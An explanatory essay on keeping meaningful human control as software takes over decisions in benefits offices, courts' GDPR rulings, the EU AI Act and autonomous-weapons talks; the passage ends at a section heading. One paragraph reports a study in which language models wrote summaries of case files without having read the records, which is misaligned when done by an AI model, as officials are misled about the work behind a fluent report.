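# Preserving meaningful human control as automated systems gradually replace human decision-makers

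## How automated systems come to take over decisions

Meaningful human control is more than a person's presence; it is control substantial enough to guide what a system does and to ground responsibility for it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons in the early 2010s, and researchers now apply it to self-driving cars, care robots and software that helps officials, doctors and recruiters make decisions. Its exact meaning remains open. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) decline to settle on one notion of it in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, and Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that no definition is accepted by everyone. The working definition above covers two things that people usually want from control: that their intentions affect what happens, and that someone answers for the result.

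Meaningful human control is an issue well beyond weapons because public offices have been handing decisions to computers since the 1960s, usually one step at a time and often with little discussion.

### Terms

A decision is a choice among outcomes that affect someone, such as a grant, a refusal, a fine or a place on a waiting list. An automated system is software, sometimes attached to machinery, that carries out steps a person would otherwise take. The legal scholar Koulu (2020) notes in *Human Control over Automation* that such systems may assist a process that people used to conduct or automate it completely. Much of the difficulty arises with systems that fall between the two.

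Substitution is the transfer of all or part of a decision from a person to an automated system, whether or not a person still signs it. The definition includes signed decisions because a signature is good evidence of who is formally responsible but rather poor evidence of who made the choice. A substitution is undisclosed if nobody has told the people it affects, the public or the responsible officials.

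Disclosure comes in two forms. Source disclosure means telling people that a message or decision came from a machine. Purpose disclosure means telling them what the operator has instructed the system to achieve, and for whom. A shop that labels its chatbot "AI assistant" has given source disclosure. If the shop has also instructed the chatbot to steer customers away from refunds, customers will not learn of that instruction from the label, though it is what they would most want to know.

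A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can change, each decision before it takes effect. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement in which people monitor, correct or stop an automated system. The European policy documents that Koulu examined also use the terms "human on the loop", for a person who watches the system run and can step in, and "human in command", for a person who decides whether to use it. None of these arrangements guarantees meaningful control. For example, a person in the loop may lack the time or information to disagree with the system.

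### An invented benefits office

Suppose that a benefits office handles 1,000 claims a day. The office is an invention, and so are its figures.

In stage 1, 20 officers decide 50 claims each, spending 9 minutes on each claim over a seven-and-a-half-hour day. In stage 2, the office installs a program that gives each claim a risk score estimating how likely it is to contain an error or fraud, but officers still decide. In stage 3, the program recommends a decision, and 2 officers confirm 500 claims each. They work the same hours, so they have 54 seconds per claim. In stage 4, the program closes 950 claims alone and officers see the 50 exceptions, which would take one person a full day at the original 9 minutes each.

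The letter to the claimant never changes. It still bears an officer's name.

Each step has an ordinary justification. The score helps officers find fraud, the recommended decision saves typing, and automatic closing clears the backlog. No one ever has to propose that a computer should decide benefit claims, yet the time officers spend on them falls from 150 hours a day to 15 in stage 3 and 7.5 in stage 4.

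It helps to ask three things about every stage: who decides, who knows it, and who could change it.

| Stage | Who decides | Who knows it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An officer | Staff and claimants | The officer |
| 2 | An officer, with a score in view | Staff know about the score; claimants do not | The officer, who can set the score aside |
| 3 | On paper an officer, in practice often the program | Staff | An officer, within 54 seconds |
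| 4 | The program for 950 claims, an officer for 50 | Staff | For the 950, only someone who can reopen a closed claim or alter the program |

Stage 3 is the hardest stage to classify. If an officer with 9 minutes would have rejected a recommendation that an officer with 54 seconds accepts, then the program decided that claim, even if the officer signed the letter. How often this happens is an empirical question that cannot be settled by looking at the office's organisation chart. In Stage 4, the program also sorts claims into routine ones and exceptions, so even an attentive officer cannot correct mistakes in the claims they never see.

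The answers can also change independently, so a remedy for one problem may not fix the other. At stage 4, the office could state in its letter that a computer made the decision. Claimants would then know who decides, but nobody would have gained any power to change the outcome. Or the office could rehire 18 officers at stage 3 without changing the letter. Officers would then read claims more carefully, but claimants would know no more about the program than before.

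"Change" can mean changing one outcome or changing the rule that produces outcomes. In stage 1, an officer who meets a claimant with a very irregular income can interpret the rule to fit the case. By stage 4, the interpretation is written into the program, and a programmer is needed to improve it.

### From caseworkers to system designers

The standard account of how automated systems took over decisions in real agencies is Bovens and Zouridis's *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). It starts from Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, an official who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over whether and how a rule applies to each case. Lipsky argued in 1980 that such officials make policy as well as carry it out, because no set of rules anticipates every case.

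Their main example is the Dutch system of student grants. Its officers once knew many applicants personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they sometimes telephoned students to ask how things were going. They could also be arbitrary. Girls might get less than boys because officers assumed a girl could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

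Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print the officers' decisions. But automating one step of a process forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it. A template for the decision letter requires fixed categories of decision, and fixed categories require a standard way of assessing cases. Once the assessment is standard, the agency knows exactly which data it needs and can put those on a form. By the early 1980s, some four decades before the current wave of AI, officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They remained formally responsible, but in practice "they merely pressed a button", as in stage 3 of the benefits office.

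A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the old officers. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff type in data, the computer decides, and a person assesses the application only if the student objects. From about 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data, so the form processors began to disappear as well. This led to a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build and maintain systems, manage the process, or answer questions and objections. People are fully involved in individual cases at street level, partly involved at screen level, and not involved in routine cases at system level.

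Dutch traffic enforcement went through the same change much faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could weigh the circumstances. A new law then moved the offence from criminal to administrative law. Cameras photographed the number plate, and a central agency issued the fines with no human intervention. Drivers could no longer get a fine reduced by showing convincingly that a road sign had been missing. At first, the penalty notice did not include the agency's telephone number.

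In both cases, discretion passed to the people who turn law into software, because someone has to settle what vague terms mean, choose among definitions and decide which databases to connect. The designers of the student-grant system, for instance, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A misreading in the software can affect every applicant to whom the rule applies, rather than only the people on one caseworker's caseload.

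Bovens and Zouridis see benefits as well as losses in this change. Software cannot be influenced by seeing who came by car, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems, programs that encode specialists' rules, supported them fully. The same research found most of the errors where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily, so they suggest in a footnote that the half-automated, screen-level office may be the worst of the three. They object that full automation handles unusual cases rigidly and that its designers escape the checks that legislatures and courts had placed on caseworkers. They call the transformation "insidious" because politicians approved the amended regulations and the computer budgets, but there was never an explicit debate on whether the change was desirable. Their remedies include parliamentary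 review of how software translates the law, hardship clauses for cases that the rules fit badly, and public access to the decision trees.

The account is explicitly limited to large "decision factories" that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases, and it leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Later research also complicated the idea that discretion simply moves upward. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports studies in which inspectors found ways to protect their room for judgement, and others in which discretion at the operational level survived but was no longer visible.

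Their update nonetheless shows that computers were deciding most routine cases. In 2014 a computer made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions, and computers decided some 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, which the system selected through fraud-risk rules or because the data were incomplete. This is very nearly stage 4. After years of additions to old software, the decision rules had become "virtually untraceable" even for IT experts. When an agency withdrew a decision that the system had stored as a code, it could not delete the code and could only attach a note that it was wrong. Formal authority had changed little, since ministers and senior managers still had to approve each new application. Zouridis and colleagues therefore conclude that the change lies in who shapes the proposals that those managers approve.

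### Judgement, drafting and advice

The Dutch systems worked because the law they applied had an if/then structure. Where a statute only listed interests for an official to weigh, a programmer had little to encode. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can read and write ordinary prose, make decisions under such statutes easier to automate. So do agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as opening files and running code, with limited supervision.

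Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Read and Ignore* that earlier automation moved discretion into the design of the system, while agents exercise it themselves. If an official instructs an agent to "have a look at the proposals", neither the official nor any designer has decided what it will do next. The researchers ran ten language models through simulated public-service tasks with files that the models could read and edit. When asked for a short summary of the files, the models produced a document in 86.0% of runs but read the substantive records in only 50.0%. The models were small or already dated by late 2026, so the percentages are a weak guide to current systems. The underlying problem is less likely to become outdated, because an official cannot tell from a fluent summary whether the model read the records.

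Advice and drafting raise the same difficulty at higher levels of government. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to move half of its government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. In September the country's Cabinet launched 32 AI advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of matters before it, the Dubai Media Office reported. Ministers still make the decisions, but they start from an assessment that software has written, much as officers do in the middle stages of the benefits office example. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, describes a similar move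 towards using AI to write federal regulations in the United States.

The Emirates then set a legal limit on the plan. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports a decree-law that bars AI systems from taking over authorities' decision-making powers and requires people to review AI-generated decisions and recommendations. On its face, this rules out stage 4 but is compatible with stage 3. The kind of review citizens get will depend on how many reviewers there are and how much time each has. Staffing is already a constraint elsewhere. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT manager at the US Agriculture Department who says the government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop.

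### Five views and four questions of fact

People who accept this history still disagree about what would keep the benefits office under human control. Some would start by telling the letter's recipients that it came from a machine, because they think people who know this can protect themselves. Others would keep a person involved in each decision, with enough time and authority to overrule the system. A group of philosophers and engineers cares more about the system's design than about who checks each claim. They think the system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and that its outcomes should be traceable to someone who understands it and accepts responsibility. Others worry less about any single office than about the combined effect of replacing people in many small ways across the state, the economy and culture. Still others think delegation is compatible with control, provided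 that people keep the power to set its terms and withdraw it.

These views rest partly on values, but they also make different bets on four questions of fact:

- Does knowing that a machine is the source reduce its influence? If people defer to a recommendation just as readily after they learn where it came from, a more honest letter respects claimants without doing much to protect them.
- Can the people who remain still overrule the machine? The two officers in stage 3 have the authority to reject any recommendation. The case for keeping them depends on whether they do so when the recommendation is wrong.
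- Do organisations replace people without disclosing it? The unchanged letter might be a rarity or a common practice, and the answer affects how much anyone can trust existing estimates of how far substitution has gone.
- Do the losses accumulate, and can people reverse them? An office that let 18 officers go last year can probably hire them back. After ten years it may have nobody left who knows how to judge a claim.

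## The case for telling people when a machine is the source

By stage 3 of the benefits office example, the letter to the claimant has become misleading. It names an officer who had 54 seconds to look at the claim, and by stage 4 it may name one who never saw it. Advocates of disclosure would start by correcting the letter.

A claimant who knows that a program decided her claim can trust the result less, ask for an officer, contest the decision, or vote for a party that promises to end the practice. If she were dealing with a private firm, she could also take her business elsewhere. A claimant who does not know can still appeal a refusal, but she may well contest the wrong mistake. If she believes that an officer misread her payslips, she will send them again, which will not help if the program matched her to another person's employment record. She also cannot vote against a practice she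 has never heard of. Concealment is therefore worse than the failure of any single safeguard, because it weakens several at once and hides that it has done so.

Disclosure also costs almost nothing, since it only adds a sentence to the letter, whereas rehiring 18 officers would be expensive. The office can add that sentence without first settling whether computers should decide benefit claims. A claimant who would rather deal with a program than with an official who judges people by their cars can welcome the disclosure too.

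### Dennett on counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and described them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*). He wanted the law to forbid both making them and passing them on.

*The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) quotes the central steps of the argument. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Counterfeit people distract and confuse us and exploit fears that we find hard to resist, which gives their operators control of our attention. The operators then control us through it, and we end up acquiescing in our own subjugation without anyone having to coerce us.

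He took his remedy from the fight against counterfeit money, and the comparison is good in at least one respect. Once forged banknotes are common, shopkeepers have to doubt every note, so forgeries harm even people who never touch one. Machines that pose as people would likewise give everyone a reason to doubt strangers who are human.

The argument applies most directly to machines that impersonate someone in conversation. The benefits program impersonates an officer only through the signature on a letter, and it does not try to hold anyone's attention. Dennett also located the danger in the machines' operators, the most powerful people, corporations and governments. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist but finds it notable that Dennett was so scathing about the leading AI companies. If those companies are the real worry, a label that reveals a machine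 but not its owner omits the more important information.

### How disclosure corrects errors and deters bias

A more practical argument concerns mistakes. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats public bodies that use algorithms, and to some extent companies, as agents of the public. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has aims of their own and can pursue them unobserved. For example, a benefits office may care more about clearing its backlog than about making correct decisions, and outsiders cannot see how often its program is wrong.

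Disclosing the data and criteria behind a decision lets claimants point out errors in it, because they know their own circumstances better than the office does. An office that expects outsiders to examine its record also has a reason to look for bias before they do. Cofone and Strandburg open with a program that Amazon developed to screen CVs, which systematically disadvantaged women. No rejected applicant could have discovered this from her own rejection, because the pattern appears only across many applicants.

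People need information about their own case to get an error corrected, but deterring bias requires giving information about the whole caseload to someone who can analyse it. Cofone and Strandburg suggest starting with error rates, broken down by group and by type of error. An office can publish these without helping anyone to cheat, and if the rates were lopsided, it would have to explain why and disclose more.

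### Five facts that a disclosure can reveal

"Telling people about the machine" can mean at least five things. The table gives sentences the benefits office could use to disclose each one. Both the office and the sentences are invented.

| Fact | Sentence the office could add to its letter | What the claimant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | "A computer program took part in this decision." | Treat the result with more caution; ask for a person |
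| Identity | "The program was ClaimCheck, version 4." | Look up its error record; find others with the same problem |
| Operator and purpose | "This office runs it to reduce overpayments." | Judge whose interests it serves; object to the policy |
| Weight | "No officer read your claim." | Ask for the first human reading of the claim |
| Reason | "The program counted your overtime in March as regular income." | Show that the overtime was a single payment |

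People need to know that a program was involved in a decision before they can discount the decision for that reason, but this fact alone is a rough guide to how much to discount it. A claimant who learns only that a program "took part" cannot tell whether a careful officer glanced at a score or the program decided alone. She would also need to know how much weight the program had and what its error record is, which requires knowing which program was used.

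When people have an alternative, whether they stop using a system depends heavily on who runs it and what it is for, as in the earlier example of the shop chatbot that steers customers away from refunds.

To appeal a decision, people mostly need to know the reason for it. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) recounts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm used by the tax authorities disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. Wrongly accused families suffered bankruptcy, lasting damage to their mental health and the removal of children into care. Victims who challenged the system were told that officials could not access its inputs. Officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so", which in a sense disclosed the source but gave the families no reason they could contest.

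To apply pressure, the public needs to know, for the whole caseload, who operates the program, what it is used for and how much weight its output carries. The weight is probably the easiest of these to misstate. At stage 3 the office could write "An officer made the final decision", which is true on paper. Publishing how long officers spend on each claim and how often they reject the program's recommendation would be more informative.

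Officials who want to reveal less usually say that claimants would game the system or that the program is a trade secret. New York City's education officials gave both reasons for not explaining the school admissions lottery to parents, according to Cofone and Strandburg. Cofone and Strandburg reply that harmful gaming requires four conditions together: the program relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure, people can change the feature it looks at, the change takes little effort or money, and it does not make them any more eligible. If the benefits office announced that it never checks claims below a certain sum, some people would claim just under that sum, and all four conditions would hold. Explaining to one claimant how the program treated her overtime does not give people a similar way to game the system.

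Supporters of disclosure find the trade secrecy objection weakest where a public body wrote or commissioned the program, because the public has already paid for the work. The objection is stronger for software bought off the shelf. Even then, an office could show sensitive details to an auditor and give claimants the reasons for their own results.

### What Article 50 requires

The European Union has now made part of this view into law. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service under their own name, and on deployers, which use them professionally. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the text, which has four main duties:

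- Providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. They need not do so where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The duty does not extend to help with standard editing, or to systems that leave the substance of the input largely unaltered.
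- Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric features must tell the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes need only a discreet notice. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

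Each duty also has an exception for certain uses that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

None of these rules would change the benefits letter. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty on chatbots applies only where the system itself communicates with people in a genuine two-way exchange. It does not cover systems that work in the background or reach people through a human intermediary. At stage 3 the officer is the intermediary, and at stage 4 the program works in the background and the letter invites no conversation. A letter to one claimant is not a publication either. And if the office prints its decisions from an ordinary template, there is no AI-generated text for a provider to mark.

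The answer changes if the office gives its correspondence to an AI agent. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* explains that the Commission's guidelines extend the first duty to agents that can deal with people as part of their work, including by handling correspondence. A claimant who wrote back to ask about her refusal would then learn that a machine was answering her, but Article 50 would still not entitle her to know that the refusal itself came from a machine.

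Other laws fill some of this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, which should cover the 950 claims at stage 4. At stage 3, the office could argue that this requirement doesn't apply because an officer decides. The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include software for assessing eligibility for public benefits, but these rules take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

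Article 50 also requires telling people only that AI is involved. For emotion recognition, the European Commission states that deployers need not explain what the system is for. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) justify the duties partly on the basis that knowing when AI is the source will help people make informed decisions. This assumes that a label changes how people weigh what they read, an assumption that experiments have since tested.

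Another assumption is that human involvement can replace disclosure, as the exceptions allow. This helps claimants only if the reviewer has time to examine the claim. For published text, the Commission requires reviewers with relevant knowledge to examine the substance deliberately, and superficial checks such as correcting spelling do not count. An officer with 54 seconds per claim might well fail that standard.

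### Labels, watermarks and signed metadata

A voluntary code of practice tells companies how they can meet the duties on generated content. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. The European Commission reports that the code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A few public bodies have also signed, including the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. For visible labels, the code offers an optional EU icon in three variants (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). For machine-readable marks, it relies mainly on watermarks and signed metadata. Systems already on the market in August had a grace period until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New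 AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the version for the company's Claude models, which builds on a method from Google DeepMind. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "grey" and "overcast", and normally picks one using a random number. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match it. As a simplified example, if a passage contains 20 choices between two equally likely words, text from another source would match the key on all 20 only about once in a million times. With 5 choices, it would do so once in 32. The method therefore fails on short texts, and the code's threshold is 200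 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to Uuk. It also fails on factual passages and most computer code, where few words are interchangeable. Light editing usually leaves some of the pattern in place, but a thorough rewrite removes it, and Raschka, an independent researcher, notes that another language model without a watermark can do the rewriting. Finding no watermark therefore does not show that a person wrote the text.

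Signed metadata is a note attached to a file that records how someone made or changed it. The main standard is C2PA, which camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs also use. The software that produces the file adds a cryptographic signature to the note, so later changes to the note can be detected. Unlike a watermark, the note can hold detailed information and gives a definite answer when it is present. But because the note is separate from the content, people can lose it accidentally when they copy, reformat or re-upload a file, as a legal summary on Mondaq points out. A screenshot of a marked image, for example, is a new file without the note. Under the code, signatories should preserve existing marks and forbid users to strip them deliberately, but neither measure binds someone who uses other software. The IPTC, a standards body for news metadata, observes that no current technique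 meets the Act's requirement to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Fact-checkers have to try each company's detector in turn for now, but signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

Even a perfect watermark would record who chose the words, which may have little to do with who made the decision. Before the watermark's launch, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases drafted by people could carry an AI signature if staff used Claude to clean up or translate them. Anthropic says that light proofreading leaves too little of a pattern to detect, but confirms that translations carry the watermark. Suppose a benefits officer reviews a claim, writes the refusal herself and has Claude translate it for the claimant. Her letter would carry a watermark, while a template letter telling another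 claimant of a decision no officer has seen would not.

### Knowing without being able to act

Several forms of control require people to know when a machine is the source, but however much marking improves, that knowledge does not give them the power to act. A claimant who discounts a refusal still does not receive the money, and she cannot go to a rival benefits office. She can appeal only if a body has the authority and staff to hear her case, and her vote helps only if a party takes up the issue. The Dutch drivers who received automatic speeding fines must have known that a camera had caught them, but they had no one who could take account of a missing road sign.

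Some kinds of control do work without the claimant's knowledge. For example, an auditor can find and correct a fault in the program by reopening a sample of closed claims. But somebody still has to tell the auditor that the program exists.

Defenders of disclosure accept that it is insufficient on its own, but do not see this as a reason to reject it. Busuioc and colleagues, writing about the draft AI Act, consider transparency an indispensable first step towards accountability. In the later steps, a court, parliament or other forum questions the information, demands a justification, and can impose consequences if the answer falls short. If nothing happens after a disclosure, they argue, these forums are at fault and should be strengthened. Not every citizen has to understand the system, because journalists, lawyers and campaign groups can act as "fire alarms" that alert parliament on behalf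 of people who lack the time or expertise.

They do insist on transparency that outsiders can check. An institution can release original material, such as data, documents and minutes, or it can explain material that it keeps hidden. They distrust explanations that outsiders cannot check, because the institution under scrutiny chooses what to include. The benefits letter has the same problem. Its sentence about overtime in March is useful to the claimant only if it gives the real reason, and she needs someone with access to the program's records to confirm that.

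The reply succeeds as a defence of disclosure, but it makes the policy more expensive than it first appeared. Adding a sentence to a letter costs almost nothing, but auditors, tribunals and officers who can reopen a claim cost a good deal, and a government that has added the sentence may feel that it has dealt with the problem. The reply also depends on operators disclosing their use of machines, which they often have reasons to hide. Public registers of algorithms are meant to counter this. Disclosure is much more useful to the claimant if the letter also gives the telephone number of someone with the time and authority to change the result.

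## The case for keeping a person at each decision

When a program assesses benefits claims, many lawyers, campaigners and officials want an officer with the time and authority to overrule it to consider each claim before the decision letter goes out. A phone number on the letter gives claimants someone to talk to only after the office has refused them. The modern wording of the demand for human review comes from arms control, where the victim of a wrong decision cannot appeal.

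### The phrase's origin in arms control

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on the law of weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), which called for a legal obligation to keep "individual attacks" under such control. In a briefing to members of the British Parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control is meaningful only if a person does more than press a button on a computer's instruction. The Dutch student-grant officers of the early 1980s would not have met this standard, because they did little more than that.

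UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people had already begun repeating the phrase without the words "individual attacks." Without those words, it could equally refer to control over a weapon system or over its critical functions, such as selecting a target. In the benefits office, an officer who considers each claim has the equivalent of control over individual attacks. A manager who approves the program and watches its results has the equivalent of control over a weapon system. The manager may control the program well and still know nothing about the woman whose overtime it misread.

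Early writers also disagreed about how close the person has to be. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for an American think tank, named three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful; and proper design, testing and training make their control effective. All three conditions could hold before an operator launches a homing missile that then finds its target alone.

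The philosopher Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wanted a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. He had argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the authority to kill cannot legitimately be given to an automated process, because the law requires somebody to judge the particular case. If hours pass between the decision and the strike, civilians may have entered the area, and nobody has judged the new situation.

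### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments still disagree about when people must control an autonomous weapon. They have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair of the expert group asking whether people always need direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

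In September 2026 the group agreed on which weapons it was discussing. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the agreed text, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The post also notes that in a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, the component that identifies a target and the component that validates it may change from one moment to the next. Keeping a person at the decision therefore requires first working out where the decision occurs.

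The same report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts matter because an operator who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little basis for an informed decision.

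What remains can be read in very different ways. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepts human control but would let each state choose its forms and methods, while Austria fears that differing national approaches would undermine international law. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey denies that the text requires constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

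The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, although a campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that by 3:30 in the morning on the last night, after Russian objections, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

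### What a person can add

Courts and legislatures have gone further with everyday decisions about loans, jobs and benefits. The reasons for wanting a person to make these decisions are partly practical and partly moral, and only some depend on people being more accurate than machines.

The practical reason is that a rule covers only the cases that the people who wrote it thought of. Suppose a claimant's income doubled in March because her employer paid two months' wages at once. An officer can notice this and ask her about it, but a program built on fixed categories will miss it unless somebody gave it a category for late wages. This reason weakens as software improves, since a language model might well flag the odd payslip too.

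An official who refuses someone money owes that person a reason they can respond to. The families in the Dutch childcare scandal never received one. An official who has to defend a refusal needs reasons she herself accepts, and she may discover when she tries to write them down that she has none. A program can also produce reasons, and they may be accurate, but defenders of human decisions argue that an official vouches for her reason and can change her mind when she hears the claimant's response.

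Another reason to keep a person at each decision is mercy, which means imposing less than the rule permits. The Dutch police officers who let speeding drivers off with a warning could show it. A programmer could write a rule that excuses first offences, but everyone who fits the description would then be entitled to the excuse, and the next hard case would fall outside the rule. Mercy is also the reason that needs the most supervision, because the same freedom allowed the old student-grant officers to give girls less than boys.

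Finally, someone has to answer for the result. A tribunal can question an officer and a manager can discipline her, and the prospect of either may make her more careful, but nobody can question or discipline a program. Many people also think that a human should always make the decision to kill. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, describes life-and-death determinations as a power previously reserved for humans.

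For these reasons, an audit does not satisfy people who hold this view. An auditor who reopens 20 of the 950 claims the program closed may find a serious fault in it, but nobody has considered the circumstances of the other 930 claimants. Whether a person must review a decision before it takes effect or may do so afterwards depends on how much of the harm can be undone. A benefits office can pay arrears, though they are of limited use to someone who has already lost her home, whereas an army cannot reverse an attack.

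### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law often allows the person to come afterwards. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. To apply it, a court has to settle five questions:

1. Is there a decision about an individual?
2. Does it rest solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal effects for her, or affect her in a similarly significant way?
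4. If so, does an exception apply? The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions that EU or national law authorises, and decisions to which she has explicitly consented.
5. Are the safeguards in place? Under the contract and consent exceptions, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions has to provide suitable safeguards of its own.

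Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so at stage 4 the office needs an exception, most likely a national law. With that exception, it may lawfully close 950 claims a day that no officer has seen. At stage 3, the office would again argue that an officer decides. Courts have dealt with two versions of that argument.

A woman called OQ in court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. When she asked about the data behind the score, SCHUFA described its method in outline and argued that lenders make the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a score that was too low led to refusal almost every time. The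 judges also wanted to avoid leaving people like OQ without an explanation. Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

The benefits office calculates its own score, so the ruling does not fit it exactly, but the reasoning is relevant to stage 2. If officers refuse nearly everyone whose score passes a certain level, the score may be the real decision, even though each officer still has 9 minutes. A high rate of agreement would not prove this, because a careful officer will usually agree with an accurate score, so the better evidence is what officers do when the score is wrong.

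Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. It argued in the Dutch courts that its staff had made the decisions, because a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding for several drivers. It held that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had failed to explain what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had.

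European data protection authorities had already taken a similar position in their guidelines on Article 22. They count a reviewer only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An officer at stage 3 has the authority, but she can hardly consider all the relevant data in 54 seconds, so the office's defence would probably fail.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

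The GDPR protects the person whom a decision affects. Article 14 of the AI Act instead places a duty on the companies that build high-risk systems, which must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own checking would show it to be wrong;
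- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 adds that the organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A manager who monitors the program at stage 4 and can switch it off might therefore satisfy much of Article 14 without reading any claims. The Act also doesn't set a minimum time per case. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as assessing benefit claims, and until August 2028 for AI built into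 regulated products.

### Five conditions for meaningful involvement

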